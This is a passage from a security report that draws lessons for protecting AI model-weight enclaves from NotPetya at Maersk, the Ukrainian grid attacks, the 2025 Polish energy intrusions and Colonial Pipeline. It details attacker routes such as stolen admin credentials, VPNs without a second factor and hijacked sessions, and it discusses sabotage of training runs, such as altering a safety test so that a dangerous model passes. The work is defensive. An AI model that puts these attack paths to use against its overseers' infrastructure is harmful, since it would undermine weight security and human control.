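The other way NotPetya spread was by exploiting a programming error in Windows file sharing. The US National Security Agency had found the error and kept it secret for years, until a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked the agency's attack code in April 2017. Microsoft had already released a patch for newer versions of Windows. According to Gofman's analysis, NotPetya used this flaw only when credentials had failed, though Maersk's technology chief later described the opposite order.

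Both methods needed an open connection to the target's file-sharing service, so a firewall that blocked the service would have stopped both. Only the first needed an account with administrator rights on the target.

### The login on 26 June

In 2019, Adam Banks, Maersk's chief technology and information officer, explained how NotPetya got the administrator account. Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* reports that M.E.Doc ran on a physical server that was due to move to the cloud. The day before the attack, a domain administrator logged on, inventoried the server and logged off. The administrator's credentials were evidently still in memory the next day, so the first credentials NotPetya stole were valid across the company. Banks said NotPetya infected 55,000 clients (staff laptops and desktops) and 7,000 servers within seven minutes, and stopped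 only because no machines were left to infect.

Maersk seems to have been very unlucky that NotPetya started with an administrator's credentials. In Gofman's laboratory tests, the malware used only one account from memory besides the one it was already running under, apparently the account that had logged on most recently. If someone junior had logged on to the server after the administrator, NotPetya might have started with much weaker credentials, though it would probably have found better ones easily.

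Gavin Ashton, who worked in Maersk's IT department, had spent two years pushing for tighter control of privileged accounts. According to extracts from his write-up in Sekurak's *Jak ransomware skutecznie przejął setki kontrolerów domen na świecie w jednej firmie?* (2020), staff often put service accounts in the local administrators' group just to make things work, and several applications might share one such account. At a company run this way, many machines will have credentials in memory that an attacker could use.

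The tier system that the Australian agency and its partners recommend would have forbidden the login on 26 June, because it bars the most powerful accounts from logging in to ordinary servers. Banks preferred a stricter rule from his time in the payments industry, where nobody held administrator rights permanently. Staff requested them for each job and got them for a limited period. He guessed that with this rule NotPetya would have hit 400 to 500 of Maersk's machines, under one percent of the actual number. He gave no calculation, so the guess mainly shows how important he thought the administrator account was.

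### How large the loss was

Banks discussed the attack again at a conference in 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* reported new figures. The only estimate from near the time of the attack is in Maersk's *Interim Report for Q2 2017* (2017), published seven weeks later.

| What was counted | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Machines infected | 55,000 clients and 7,000 servers | Banks in 2019, Computer Weekly |
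| Machines destroyed | 49,000 laptops and 3,500 of 6,200 servers | Banks in 2019, Computer Weekly |
| Machines rebuilt in ten days | 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers | Steinberg and colleagues |
| Machines the company had | 65,000 user devices and 16,500 servers | Banks in 2025, Infosecurity Magazine |
| Cost, first estimate | $200–300 million | Maersk, August 2017 |
| Cost, second estimate | $350 million | Banks in 2019, Computer Weekly |
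| Cost, third estimate | $700 million, without lost revenue | Banks in 2025, Infosecurity Magazine |

One article gives the number of infected servers as 7,000 but the total as only 6,200, perhaps because only one of the figures includes virtual servers. Deloitte, which helped with the recovery, describes all of Maersk's Windows capability as destroyed, but by Banks's count more than two fifths of the servers survived. The damage was still clearly extensive. Several people give a figure of nearly 50,000 laptops, and a support team at the Copenhagen headquarters found eight working computers out of 3,492.

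The seven-minute figure is less certain because nobody has published a log. Andy Powell, Maersk's head of security, gave the same figure in a talk covered by The Daily Swig's *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*, and added that most of the damage took about an hour. Idaho National Laboratory interprets this as seven minutes of spreading followed by an hour of encryption, which seems the most natural reading.

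Staff could not have disconnected the network by hand in time. Disconnecting it took about two hours according to Steinberg and colleagues, and six to eight hours according to Banks. Maersk has since installed software that automatically cuts off suspicious machines. Banks credited it with confining related malware to one employee's computer in Russia in November 2018, but acknowledged that the two attacks were not identical.

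The cost estimates measure different things. Chief executive Søren Skou said the first covered lost revenue, extra work during the attack and the cost of resolving it, according to Fox Business' *Maersk Posts Surprise Loss, Warns of Cyberattack Impact*. It is the most authoritative because Maersk gave it to investors, but the company made it early, and some staff reportedly thought it was too low. Idaho National Laboratory includes $30 million of recovery costs in the second estimate, but Computer Weekly describes that estimate as lost revenue alone. The third is more than twice the first even though it excludes lost revenue, and no public breakdown explains the difference.

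### One directory and one switched-off copy

Maersk had about 150 domain controllers around the world, which kept their copies of the login directory synchronised. If one failed, the others could restore it. This protected against a broken disk or an office fire, but only if some of the other controllers were still working. NotPetya destroyed every controller that was online, along with almost all the online backups of the directory.

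The malware had not infected the mainframes, the Linux machines or the storage network, and the recovery team found backups for most individual servers. But a restored Windows server needs a domain controller to determine who may log in and what they may do. Without the directory, Maersk would have had to recreate its accounts, groups and permissions from scratch before most of those backups were of much use. The server holding the index of the backups' contents was also infected.

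Maersk lacked a deliberate offline backup of the one system the others depended on. The Cipher Brief overstates this by writing that Maersk had no backups.

The accounts agree that one domain controller survived because it happened to be disconnected. Banks and Powell both place it in Lagos, where Banks said a 48-hour power cut had taken it offline. The Columbia study places it in Ghana and reports that the connection there was too slow to send the data, so an employee took it to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew to Britain. These may be two versions of the same journey. Banks thought the surviving copy saved up to four weeks.

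Even with that copy, Maersk needed nine days to restore the directory. Powell called this "not good enough" and thought the target should be 24 hours. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC*, restoring all the global applications took two weeks and rebuilding the laptops took four.

Many companies still have the same weakness. *Four in 800 recovered on time* (Heaton, 2026) summarises figures from Fenix24, a firm that helps ransomware victims. Of its clients, 94 percent had tied their backup systems to the same directory as everything else, and 99.2 percent had no documented plan for rebuilding their login systems. The rates among companies in general are probably lower, because Fenix24 sells help with this problem and companies that recover easily are less likely to call it.

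### Was there a boundary to cross?

Nobody has publicly described a protected segment at Maersk. Banks came close to ruling one out when he told a Gartner conference in 2019 that the company could not gather its data in one place and put every defence around it, because ports, customs offices and customers all needed the data. IT executives had warned about poor segmentation. According to Steinberg and colleagues, staff had planned and budgeted a network redesign, but it never went ahead, partly because it didn't count towards the executives' performance targets.

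Maersk later told investors, however, that the malware had hit only its container businesses and that six of its nine businesses had kept working normally. Fortune's *Shipping Giant Maersk Suffering Global Outage After Petya Ransomware Attack* (2017), published on the day of the attack, reported the company as saying that all its units were affected, including drilling and oil production. The later statement is probably more reliable, but it doesn't explain what protected the six. They may have had their own login directories or firewalls, or their staff may have pulled out the cables quickly enough. If separate directories protected them, that would be the best evidence for separate administration in the whole Maersk case, but nobody has said whether they did.

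The usual explanation for the disaster is a flat network, one in which any machine can contact any other. Steinberg and colleagues argue that the damage would have been far smaller if Maersk's machines had not all been on a single network, and The Cipher Brief makes the same point more bluntly. Ashton agreed that segmentation would have slowed the malware, but he considered privileged access "the fundamental risk we had failed to address". He is not a neutral judge, because he had campaigned on that issue, but he knew the systems first-hand.

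Suppose Maersk had put strict firewalls between its offices but kept the same administrator account. NotPetya could not have opened file-sharing connections from Odessa to laptops in Copenhagen, and most of those laptops would probably have survived. But the firewalls would still have had to allow file sharing with the domain controllers, because Windows machines collect their settings from them that way, and NotPetya used the same service. The stolen account had full rights on the domain controllers, which had to communicate with one another to stay synchronised. Maersk might well have lost its directory even if its laptops had survived.

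If the network had stayed flat but nobody had held permanent administrator rights, NotPetya could still have contacted every machine, but most would have rejected its credentials. It would then have tried the flaw in file sharing. Banks said Maersk had patched appropriately against this flaw, but Ashton thought better patching would have helped, and some servers reportedly still ran Windows 2000, which Microsoft no longer supported. Each unpatched machine would have given the malware another set of credentials to try, and the final damage would have depended on whose credentials it found.

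The flat network therefore seems to explain the number of laptops infected better, and the shared administrator account seems to explain the loss of the directory better. A weight enclave is more like the directory than like a laptop. It is a small group of valuable machines that have to accept some connections, and controlling accounts matters more for such machines.

An experiment by the security firm NCC Group supports part of this. The firm built a harmless copy of NotPetya, called EternalGlue, for a client that wanted to know what the original would have done to its network. Brough's *EternalGlue revisited* describes the first live test, which ran in an engineering network isolated from the client's corporate systems. The copy started on one machine with low privileges and found three others that lacked the patch. Using credentials it found there, it spread through the whole department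 within ten minutes and took over the domain controller two minutes later. When the client stopped the test after 45 minutes, the copy had infected all 107 machines.

EternalGlue took longer to spread through the corporate network. It needed half an hour to find an unpatched computer, in Switzerland, and a protective setting on some accounts then slowed it down. A configuration mistake in a software development network eventually let it spread to more than 200 machines in 15 minutes. The starting account made the greatest difference: according to Infosecurity Magazine, the copy did not spread with an ordinary user's rights but always did with the highest administrator rights.

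Isolating the engineering network from the outside did not protect the machines inside once one of them was infected. The test covered only one company, and it can't show whether the network's outer boundary would have held, because NCC Group had restricted the addresses that EternalGlue could attack.

### Separate administration for a weight enclave

A company that wants its enclave to survive the loss of the research network has to separate everything that gives authority over the enclave's machines, starting with the login directory. The enclave needs its own domain controllers, or their equivalent, with no trust relationship to the research network's directory. A trust relationship makes one directory accept logins that another has checked, so an intruder who controls one directory may be able to log in to the other.

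Administrators also need separate accounts for the enclave, with different passwords and hardware keys, and separate computers for using those accounts. An engineer who manages the enclave from the laptop they use for email may leave enclave credentials in that laptop's memory, as Maersk's administrator did on the M.E.Doc server. Time-limited rights, like those Banks knew from the payments industry, would reduce what an intruder could find there.

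Virtual machines are easier to overlook. Many companies run dozens of them on each physical computer and control them all from one program, such as VMware's vCenter. NotPetya left Maersk's vCenter damaged and unstable. Whoever controls such a program can usually pause, delete or copy a virtual machine without logging in to it. If enclave and research machines share that program, its administrators can copy disks that contain weights.

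The SL5 draft goes further and calls for AI chips that can deny the host computer access to their memory, which would protect a model even from someone who controls the host. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current chips fall short of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, the protection partly depends on security features in the host's main processor. For now it is safest to assume that anyone who administers the host can read the weights.

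Attackers can also do damage through device-management software, without using malware. In March 2026, someone took over an administrator account at Stryker, a US maker of medical devices, and used it to create another account with the highest rights. The attacker then used the wipe command in Microsoft Intune, which manages company devices, to erase nearly 80,000 of them in three hours. Security Affairs' *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* attributes these details to an unnamed source quoted by the news site BleepingComputer, though Stryker confirmed that there was no malware.

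A week later CISA urged US organisations to tighten such systems. Its recommendations included requiring a second administrator to approve sensitive actions, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Urges Endpoint Management System Hardening Following Stryker Incident*. This is a good rule, but it also has to cover the creation of administrators. Otherwise an intruder who controls one administrator account could create another and use it to give the second approval. A weight enclave would be safer still if its machines were not enrolled in the company-wide tool.

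Running two directories takes more work, because the company has to patch both and close two sets of accounts when someone leaves. It may also be tempted to let one small team run both, which is acceptable only if the team keeps the accounts and computers separate.

The company can test the separation under worst-case conditions by giving testers the research network's most powerful account and control of every machine allowed to connect to the enclave. The testers then try to log in to an enclave machine, restart it, reinstall it, copy its disk or delete its backup. If any attempt succeeds, the two networks still share an administrator.

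### Offline copies of checkpoints

Separate accounts make destruction less likely, but an intruder may still take over an enclave administrator's account, so the company needs at least one copy of its weights that no online account can delete. During training, this means copying checkpoints to storage that staff then disconnect. Banks suggested rotating backups offline every week. If a training run costs $1 million a day, a weekly copy puts up to $7 million of work at risk. Daily copies would reduce that to about $1 million, but staff would have to connect and handle the storage seven times as often.

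To recover, staff need the enclave's login directory, the software that runs the model, the decryption keys and a list of what is stored where, as well as the checkpoints. Maersk had usable backups but no usable index. The only convincing test of recovery is to rebuild a working enclave on clean machines, using nothing from the existing network.

The newest copy may also be the wrong one to restore. Maersk's server in Ukraine had the malicious update for five days before anything visibly happened, so restoring a backup from that week could have reinstalled the back door. An AI company might similarly find that someone tampered with a model several checkpoints ago. This is a reason to keep at least one older copy.

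None of these copies helps against theft. NotPetya was built to destroy, and Maersk reported that no data had gone to outsiders. Instead of infecting 55,000 machines, a thief with the same administrator account would log in to the one server that held the weights and try to look like an administrator at work. The seven minutes also don't indicate how quickly someone could remove the weights, because a worm only has to send a small program to each machine, while a thief has to get a very large file out.

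Each offline copy also needs guarding. A domain controller stores the scrambled passwords of everyone in its domain, so the disk from Lagos that rescued Maersk would also have been very valuable to a thief, and one or two employees carried it between continents. Encrypting a checkpoint and keeping the key elsewhere makes such a journey much safer, but a company that loses the key also loses the copy. A sensible compromise is probably two or three encrypted copies in guarded rooms, with two people needed to open either the storage or the safe that holds the keys.

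## Remote control through operators' own tools: the Ukrainian grid, 2015 to 2022

Electricity distributors, the companies that carry power from the high-voltage grid to homes and businesses, run many unstaffed substations. Dispatchers in a control room send commands over a control network to open and close the substations' circuit breakers, the switches that connect or cut off a line. Some employees also need to reach that network from the office or home, so distributors often give them a VPN login and remote desktop software.

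On 23 December 2015, intruders used tools of this kind to switch off substations at three Ukrainian distributors. About 225,000 customers lost power in the first publicly acknowledged blackout caused by a cyberattack. Unlike Maersk, these companies had a known internal boundary, with their control systems on separate networks. Office users had to log in to a VPN to reach those networks, and the intruders did so with employees' passwords.

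The main technical account is E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). E-ISAC, the North American power industry's centre for sharing threat information, worked on it with specialists from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation.

### From an email to the circuit breakers

The attackers began by emailing Word and Excel files to office staff. Sobczak and Behr (2016), in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*, report that the subject line was "Mobilization", a plausible topic in a country at war. Each file asked the reader to enable macros, small programs embedded in a document. Enabling them installed BlackEnergy 3, which gave the attackers a connection to that computer. They didn't need a software flaw, because running macros is a normal function of Microsoft Office.

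Nobody knows exactly when the attackers got in. Idaho National Laboratory traces the earliest suspicious email to May 2014, 19 months before the blackout, but that email was part of a campaign aimed at Ukraine's railways and may not have given the attackers access. E-ISAC thinks they gained access through a wider campaign in spring 2015. Even if that later date is right, they had access for more than six months before the blackout.

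The attackers spent much of that time in the office networks, recording keystrokes and collecting passwords. Idaho National Laboratory thinks they probably took the VPN credentials for the control networks from the domain controllers. In at least one case they also created their own accounts. The VPNs apparently required only a username and password, so the attackers could log in to the control networks as employees and look around.

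The attackers had to learn a different grid management product at each distributor. They also studied the converters that pass commands from the control network to substation equipment, and wrote malicious firmware for them. E-ISAC is highly confident that the attackers tested their tools beforehand, probably on their own equipment.

At about 3:30 pm on 23 December, dispatchers at Chernivtsioblenergo saw their cursors move across the screen and open breakers. The attackers were using remote administration tools already on the dispatchers' machines. The attackers struck Prykarpattyaoblenergo at 4:06 pm. Staff filmed the moving cursor but couldn't intervene with their own mice and keyboards. Staff at one company disabled the administrator account the attackers were using, but the attackers switched to another.

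Sobczak and Behr describe moving cursors at all three distributors, but Idaho National Laboratory reports a different method at Kyivoblenergo. There the attackers ran a copy of the dispatchers' program on a machine of their choosing and sent commands directly to the control server, so they did not need to use anyone's screen.

Kyivoblenergo reported losing seven substations at 110 kilovolts and 23 at 35 kilovolts for three hours. E-ISAC counted at least 27 lost substations across all three companies and suspected the total was higher. It must have been, since Kyivoblenergo alone reported 30. Idaho National Laboratory gives a total of at least 57.

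The attackers caused the blackout by opening the breakers themselves, with the companies' own software. Early reports blamed malware, but E-ISAC insists that neither BlackEnergy 3 nor KillDisk, which the attackers used to wipe computers, could have caused it. This matters for a weight enclave that runs only signed programs. Such a rule might have kept the card-stealing software off Target's tills, but E-ISAC concludes that a list of approved programs would not have prevented the final stage in Ukraine, because the remote-control tools were approved.

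### Why recovery took months

The attackers had also prepared for the distributors' response.

| What the attackers did | How it slowed recovery |
|---|---|
| Overwrote the firmware of the converters in substations | Dispatchers could not close breakers remotely, even from a clean computer |
| Wiped workstations and servers with KillDisk | Staff lost their view of the grid |
| Changed passwords | Staff could not log back in |
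| Scheduled backup power supplies to switch off | A control centre lost power during the blackout and could not restart its systems |
| Flooded a call centre with thousands of calls | Customers could not report outages or get information |

Power returned within about six hours because engineers travelled to the substations and operated them by hand. The converters took much longer to replace. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the distributors still could not operate the affected breakers remotely more than two months later. E-ISAC rates the effect as low for Ukraine's power system as a whole, but probably high or critical for the three companies.

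The public record is unusually good for an attack of this kind. Investigators had malware samples, interviews with operators and some logs from the control systems, and E-ISAC gave its highest credibility score to the finding that a cyberattack caused the outages. But a US government team that interviewed staff could not independently review the technical evidence, and nobody had recorded the network traffic. No one has published the firewall rules between the office and control networks, so while it is well established that the attackers crossed the boundary by VPN, it is much less clear how strict the boundary was otherwise. Robert Lipovsky, a researcher at the security firm ESET, told Sobczak and Behr that "it shouldn't have been so easy".

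### What changed in 2016 and 2022

In December 2016, attackers hit Ukrenergo, Ukraine's national grid operator. According to a press account quoted by Election Law Blog, they opened every breaker at a transmission station north of Kyiv just before midnight. Operators switched the power back on about an hour later.

This time malware sent the commands, so the attackers no longer needed to move a cursor. It could use several of the protocols through which control centres communicate with substation equipment. US-CERT's *TA17-163A* (2017), a US government alert, calls the malware CrashOverride, while ESET named it Industroyer. Removing remote desktop software from the dispatchers' computers would not have been enough to stop it, because substation equipment often carries out any correctly formed command it receives.

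In the October 2022 attack, the attackers reached the victim's control software through the hypervisor, the program that hosted the virtual machine it ran on. They may have had access to the control system for up to three months. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) describes the case, which the security firm Mandiant investigated, and attributes the attack to Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence.

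On 10 October the attackers attached a disc image to the virtual machine, which was set to run discs automatically. A script on the disc ran a second script, which probably started a utility that came with the control software and gave it a text file of commands. Proska and colleagues could not recover that file, but they think it contained commands to open the substations' breakers. The utility worked because the victim was still using an outdated version of the software. In 2014 the manufacturer had disabled, by default, the interface that the utility relied on.

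The power went out as Russia began several days of missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure. Mandiant did not publish how many customers were affected, and The Record's *Ukraine energy facility took unique Sandworm hit on day of missile strikes* (2023) describes the outage only as temporary. Two days later the attackers wiped computers in the office network but not the control system. Proska and colleagues found this odd because wiping the control system would have destroyed evidence. They suggest that two teams had failed to coordinate.

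Inside the control network, the 2022 attack was simpler than the two before it. In 2015 the attackers prepared custom firmware and a wiper and operated the breakers by hand, and in 2016 they used sophisticated malware built to attack grids. In 2022 they needed only a few scripts and a program the victim had already installed. Proska and colleagues estimate that the attackers may have developed this part of the attack in as little as two months.

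### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and two plants that produce both heat and electricity. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, covers the farms and the larger plant, which supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska linked the attacks to a group associated with Russia's Federal Security Service. The security firms ESET and Dragos blamed a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026). The attackers may therefore be unconnected to those who attacked Ukraine, but the attacks involved the same kind of boundary.

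The route into the smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, was new. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reconstructs it from the logs that survived. The attackers first took over the firewall at a wind farm, whose VPN did not require a second factor. From there they logged in to a mobile router that connected the farm to a private mobile network run by the regional grid operator. That network let any device contact any other. The attackers scanned it and found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password. The controller was also connected to the plant's control network, so they turned on its remote login service and tunnelled through it into that network.

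Once inside, the attackers tried twice, three days apart, to log in to the plant's own firewall. Both attempts failed, but they had already bypassed it. On 29 December they put several industrial controllers into stop mode and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. Staff responded quickly enough that customers lost neither heat nor electricity, although the attackers were still in the network when the repairs began.

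The plant's firewall apparently rejected every login attempt. But the grid operator's mobile network provided another way in, and the plant did not control who else was on it. CERT Polska now advises companies to trust such a network no more than the internet if they cannot check its configuration. An AI company could have a similar problem with a connection that a chip supplier or cloud provider maintains for its own purposes.

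### What passes through with a session

A firewall or VPN controls whether a connection may open. If it allows a remote desktop session, keystrokes and mouse movements go in and pictures of the screen come out, all in an encrypted stream. The firewall cannot distinguish a user opening one breaker for maintenance from one opening thirty to cause a blackout. The machine inside carries out each instruction with the user's rights, so anyone who controls the user's end of the session can do whatever the user could. The protected segment is therefore only as secure as the weakest computer from which a privileged user may log in, and that computer is usually outside the segment, where people read email.

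This argument has limits, because a session carries only its user's rights, which may be small. An intruder using the session of an operator who can switch only the eastern substations cannot control the western ones. The company can also disable file transfer and the shared clipboard, which makes it much harder to steal a large file through the session but does not stop an intruder from opening breakers. But intruders are rarely confined to one user's rights for long. The attackers in 2015 had spare accounts ready when the staff disabled one.

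Experts disagreed about how strictly to limit remote access. In Dark Reading's *Lessons From The Ukraine Electric Grid Hack*, the industrial security consultant Ralph Langner argued that operators of critical infrastructure should not allow remote access to control systems at all. Robert Lee of SANS, who co-wrote the E-ISAC analysis, would limit it to people who need it. Langner's rule is safer and would have closed the VPN route. Lee's is more practical, but a company that adopts it still has to decide how much harm a single stolen session can do.

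### Testing the remedies against 2015

Multifactor authentication would have prevented the attackers from using stolen passwords alone to move from the office network to the control network. They might have given up or found another way in. The emails, malware and thefts in the office network would still have happened.

An intruder who controls the user's laptop can wait for the user to log in with a one-time code, then send commands through the open session. A hardware key doesn't prevent this if the system asks for it only at login, because the key doesn't confirm who sends the commands that follow. Asking for the key again before each dangerous command is better, but a compromised laptop can display one command and send another, so the user also needs to see the real command on a separate device. E-ISAC expected attackers to turn next to suppliers and remote staff whose VPN uses split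 tunnelling, which leaves a computer connected to the internet and the protected network at the same time.

The second authentication factor also has to apply to every account. At the larger Polish plant, the attackers used several VPN accounts that were defined only on the VPN device and had no second factor.

E-ISAC also recommended an intermediate machine, often called a jump host. Users log in to it and start a second session from there, and the firewall accepts connections to the protected segment only from the jump host. This gives the company one place to record sessions, look for odd ones and cut them off. In Ukraine it might have exposed the months of exploration before the attack. Lee pointed out that traffic in control networks is mostly predictable, so multiple VPN connections at unusual times should have stood out. A jump host would have helped less during the attack, because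 the attackers at Prykarpattyaoblenergo needed only 20 to 30 minutes to cause an outage, and someone with the authority to disconnect everybody would have had to be watching.

At the larger Polish plant, the attackers used the plant's own jump hosts. Its VPN portal offered users shortcuts to these machines, and some shortcuts had a username and password stored in them, so the attackers could get through without entering another password. They then moved around by remote desktop, as the plant's staff did, which CERT Polska believes helped them avoid suspicion. They reached a domain controller and used it to send out a wiper. Detection software on the plant's computers saved them. It had planted decoy files and blocked the wiper when it began altering them, which stopped it on more than 100 machines where it had already started.

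A jump host is therefore a good place to monitor activity, but it passes on whatever an apparently legitimate user types. An attacker taking control of it is also dangerous, because it can connect to everything behind the boundary.

A more restrictive approach replaces full sessions with a short list of permitted commands. E-ISAC suggested limiting each workstation to one part of the grid and requiring the operator to confirm an action. In 2015, the workstation limit could have reduced the number of breakers the attackers opened from each screen. Confirmation alone would have done little, because attackers who controlled the mouse could also have confirmed the action.

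The control server has to enforce these limits. If only the program on the dispatcher's screen enforces them, an intruder can send commands to the server from another program, much as the attackers did at Kyivoblenergo. The server should also limit the rate of commands. A dispatcher might well need to open breakers at any one of 30 substations, but rarely at all of them within minutes. An intruder who controls the dispatcher's laptop could still send permitted commands up to the limit, and opening even one breaker can do harm if it supplies a hospital.

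An attack in Poland shows that intruders can bypass a narrow channel by logging in to the device that carries it. Grid operators there require commands to wind farms to travel over a serial link, using a protocol designed for controlling equipment. This was a sensible restriction, and the equipment complied with it at the wind farm where the attack on the smaller plant began. But no one had set any requirement for the administration page of the router that carried the link. The page was reachable from the farm's ordinary network, and the attackers used it to log in to the router.

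A two-person approval rule would have applied at the last stage, before the breakers opened. If the server had held any command affecting more than a few substations until a second dispatcher agreed, the attackers would have needed to control two people's accounts. They could probably have done so, because they had taken many credentials and some companies' dispatchers worked at neighbouring screens on the same network. For the rule to work, the second person has to read the command as the server received it and approve it from a separate computer with a separate hardware key. Neither person should be able to create a new approver.

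Even a well-designed rule fails if the second person approves everything, which is likely when requests are frequent and nearly always harmless. Approval also takes time, and a dispatcher dealing with a fallen power line may have to act within seconds. A grid company would therefore need an emergency exception, which an intruder could try to use.

Of the four remedies, multifactor authentication would have been the cheapest and would probably have disrupted the 2015 attack most, because stolen passwords were central to it. It is among the weakest against an attacker who already controls the user's laptop, because it only checks who opened the session. Narrow commands and separate approval help more in that case because they limit what the session can do.

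### Researchers' sessions into an enclave

At an AI company, the equivalent of the distributors' VPN is the session a researcher opens from a laptop on the connected network into the weight enclave. If that session gives the researcher a command line on the machines that hold the weights, an intruder on the laptop gets one too. The SL5 draft avoids this by forbidding interactive work in the enclave and offering a fixed menu of requests, which is close to Langner's position. A company that keeps its research network online has more reason to follow the draft, because its researchers' laptops are easier to compromise.

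For model weights, the Ukrainian cases are most directly relevant to sabotage. An intruder with a researcher's access rights might stop a training run, delete checkpoints, replace a dataset or change the learning rate, which determines how much each training step alters the weights. They could also change a safety test so that a dangerous model passes. The harmful instruction may be only a few characters long, and none of these actions requires the weights to leave the building, so a limit on outbound traffic would not prevent them.

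A training run can usually continue for hours or days without anyone changing its settings, which gives an AI company an advantage over an electricity distributor. The company can therefore block remote changes by default and allow them briefly when a researcher has a reason. Researchers can still read progress charts and send questions to the model, subject to limits on the answers. Changes to a large run and any deletion of checkpoints can require a second person's approval, since a ten-minute delay rarely matters. E-ISAC advised grid companies to prepare a way to pause all commands from machines they no longer trust. The equivalent for an enclave would be a switch that blocks every researcher's changes while training continues. Security staff should be able to use it without first proving that an attack is under way.

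The fixed menu needs the same scrutiny as the wind farm's serial link. An option called "run an evaluation" is broad if the researcher can attach any program to it, and one called "change settings" may let the researcher change where the run loads its data from. The service that receives the requests also has an administration page, and if researchers' laptops can reach that page, an intruder can bypass the menu. The same is true of the hypervisor the service runs on, as in 2022, when the attackers did not have to get past the control software's login screen.

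People notice a blackout immediately, but a slightly damaged model could go unnoticed for months. Even a visible failure can look like an accident. When the turbine stopped at the smaller Polish plant during maintenance, the staff assumed the contractor's engineers had made a mistake. CERT Polska investigated it as a possible attack only because it knew of the other attacks that day. Training runs often fail or behave strangely for innocent reasons, so researchers would have even more reason to assume an accident.

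The plant's operators reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded backups, which shortened the outage but erased the logs. The attackers had also damaged the controller they entered through, and investigators could recover nothing useful from it. An AI company should send a record of every request to storage that researchers' accounts cannot alter, and copy the state of a failed run before restarting it. Staff can then compare the settings and data the run used with those that two people approved. If the settings or data differ and nobody can explain why, the company should treat the run as possible sabotage and return to a checkpoint from before the change.

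## Depending on a network that has been breached: Colonial Pipeline, 2021

In May 2021, ransomware infected the office network of Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel carrier. The attack led to a five-day shutdown of the company's pipeline, which supplies nearly half the fuel used on the East Coast. Nothing on the public record shows that the intruders entered the control network. Colonial shut the pipeline down itself, whereas in Ukraine the attackers had opened the breakers.

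The evidence that nobody crossed into the control network comes from official statements. *DarkSide Ransomware*, an advisory that CISA and the FBI issued four days after the shutdown, reported no indication that the ransomware had directly affected that network. A month later Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, testified under oath that Mandiant had so far confirmed no evidence of intruders there, according to the transcript in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022). Nobody released a technical report, so Idaho National Laboratory's *DarkSide Ransomware Attack on Colonial Pipeline* (2022) infers some of the intruders' methods from other attacks with the same ransomware.

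### From an old VPN profile to a ransom note

The earliest known sign of the intruders is a login to Colonial's VPN on 29 April. According to *Prepared Statement* (Carmakal, 2021), the written testimony of Mandiant's chief technology officer, they used an employee's username and password with a legacy VPN profile, an old set of connection settings that didn't require a one-time code. Blount said staff normally needed a token as well as a password for remote access, and that penetration tests had not revealed the old profile. Multifactor authentication on every profile would probably have stopped this login.

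Investigators later found the password in a batch of leaked passwords. Idaho National Laboratory treats that batch as the intruders' source, but Carmakal said in an interview published in Governing's *Bad Password Gave Colonial Pipeline Hackers Access* that investigators might never know how the intruders got the password.

The intruders copied nearly 100 GB of data in two hours and then encrypted Colonial's office systems. They used DarkSide, a ransomware service whose owners supplied the software to partners and shared the profits.

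According to *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (Blount, 2021), an employee found a ransom note on a machine in the office network just before 5:00 am on 7 May. The employee told the operations supervisor in the control centre, who ordered a shutdown. Staff began it at about 5:55 and by 6:10 had confirmed that all 5,500 miles of pipeline, with about 260 delivery points, had stopped.

Colonial did not yet know whether it also faced a physical attack, so employees drove more than 29,000 miles to inspect the line. They read gauges by hand while, in Blount's words, "our OT was not visible". They kept the fuel under pressure to speed up the restart, and within hours they were running some local lines manually.

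That evening Blount decided to negotiate with the attackers, and Colonial paid 75 bitcoins, about $4.4 million, the next day. He told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that he hadn't known how much of the network the attack had affected. Colonial turned out to have good backups, but Mandiant needed days to go through them. The attackers' decryption tool worked, though not perfectly. The US Department of Justice later recovered 63.7 of the bitcoins.

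Colonial began restarting its lines on the evening of 12 May. By then drivers had been panic-buying for days and, according to one senator, nearly 16,000 petrol stations had run out of fuel.

### Why the company stopped the fuel

There are two explanations for the shutdown, and each points to a different weakness.

*Operational dependence* means that a protected segment needs systems outside it to do its job. *Verifiable isolation* means that the segment's owner can show, during an attack, that it is untouched. A control network that could run alone for months might still have to stop if nobody could tell whether intruders were inside it. One with flawless logs might stop because its delivery schedule came from an office computer.

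Blount said the supervisor shut the pipeline down to keep the malware out of the control network, if it wasn't there already. On this account, the problem was that Colonial couldn't verify that the control network was isolated. Nobody knew where the attack had started or how far it had gone, and Colonial probably didn't know for days whether the intruders could affect the controls. Blount told the senators that even a "one percent chance" that they had got in made the shutdown worthwhile.

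The fear was reasonable, because the two networks were connected. Kim Zetter's Zero Day article *Ransomware Infection on Colonial Pipeline Shows Potential for Worse Gas Disruption* describes the link. A computer in the control network recorded how much fuel each distributor received and sent the figures through a data gateway and a firewall to the office network, where a ticketing system used them to prepare invoices. Zetter's source said data flowed mostly one way but nothing stopped it from flowing both ways. He worked for a company that fed fuel into the pipeline, so he may not have known how Colonial had configured its firewall. Zetter also cited a US government alert from the previous year about ransomware that had crossed from the office network to the control network at a natural gas facility.

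The other explanation for the shutdown is operational dependence on the billing system. In a CNN report carried by KVIA as *Colonial Pipeline reportedly did pay ransom to cyber hackers*, three people briefed on the matter said that Colonial halted the pipeline because the attack had compromised its billing system and the company was worried that it couldn't work out what to charge. Colonial owns none of the fuel it carries, so it needs reliable records of who put fuel in and who took it out. When CNN asked about this, a spokesperson said the company had taken systems offline to contain the threat, but neither confirmed nor denied a concern about billing.

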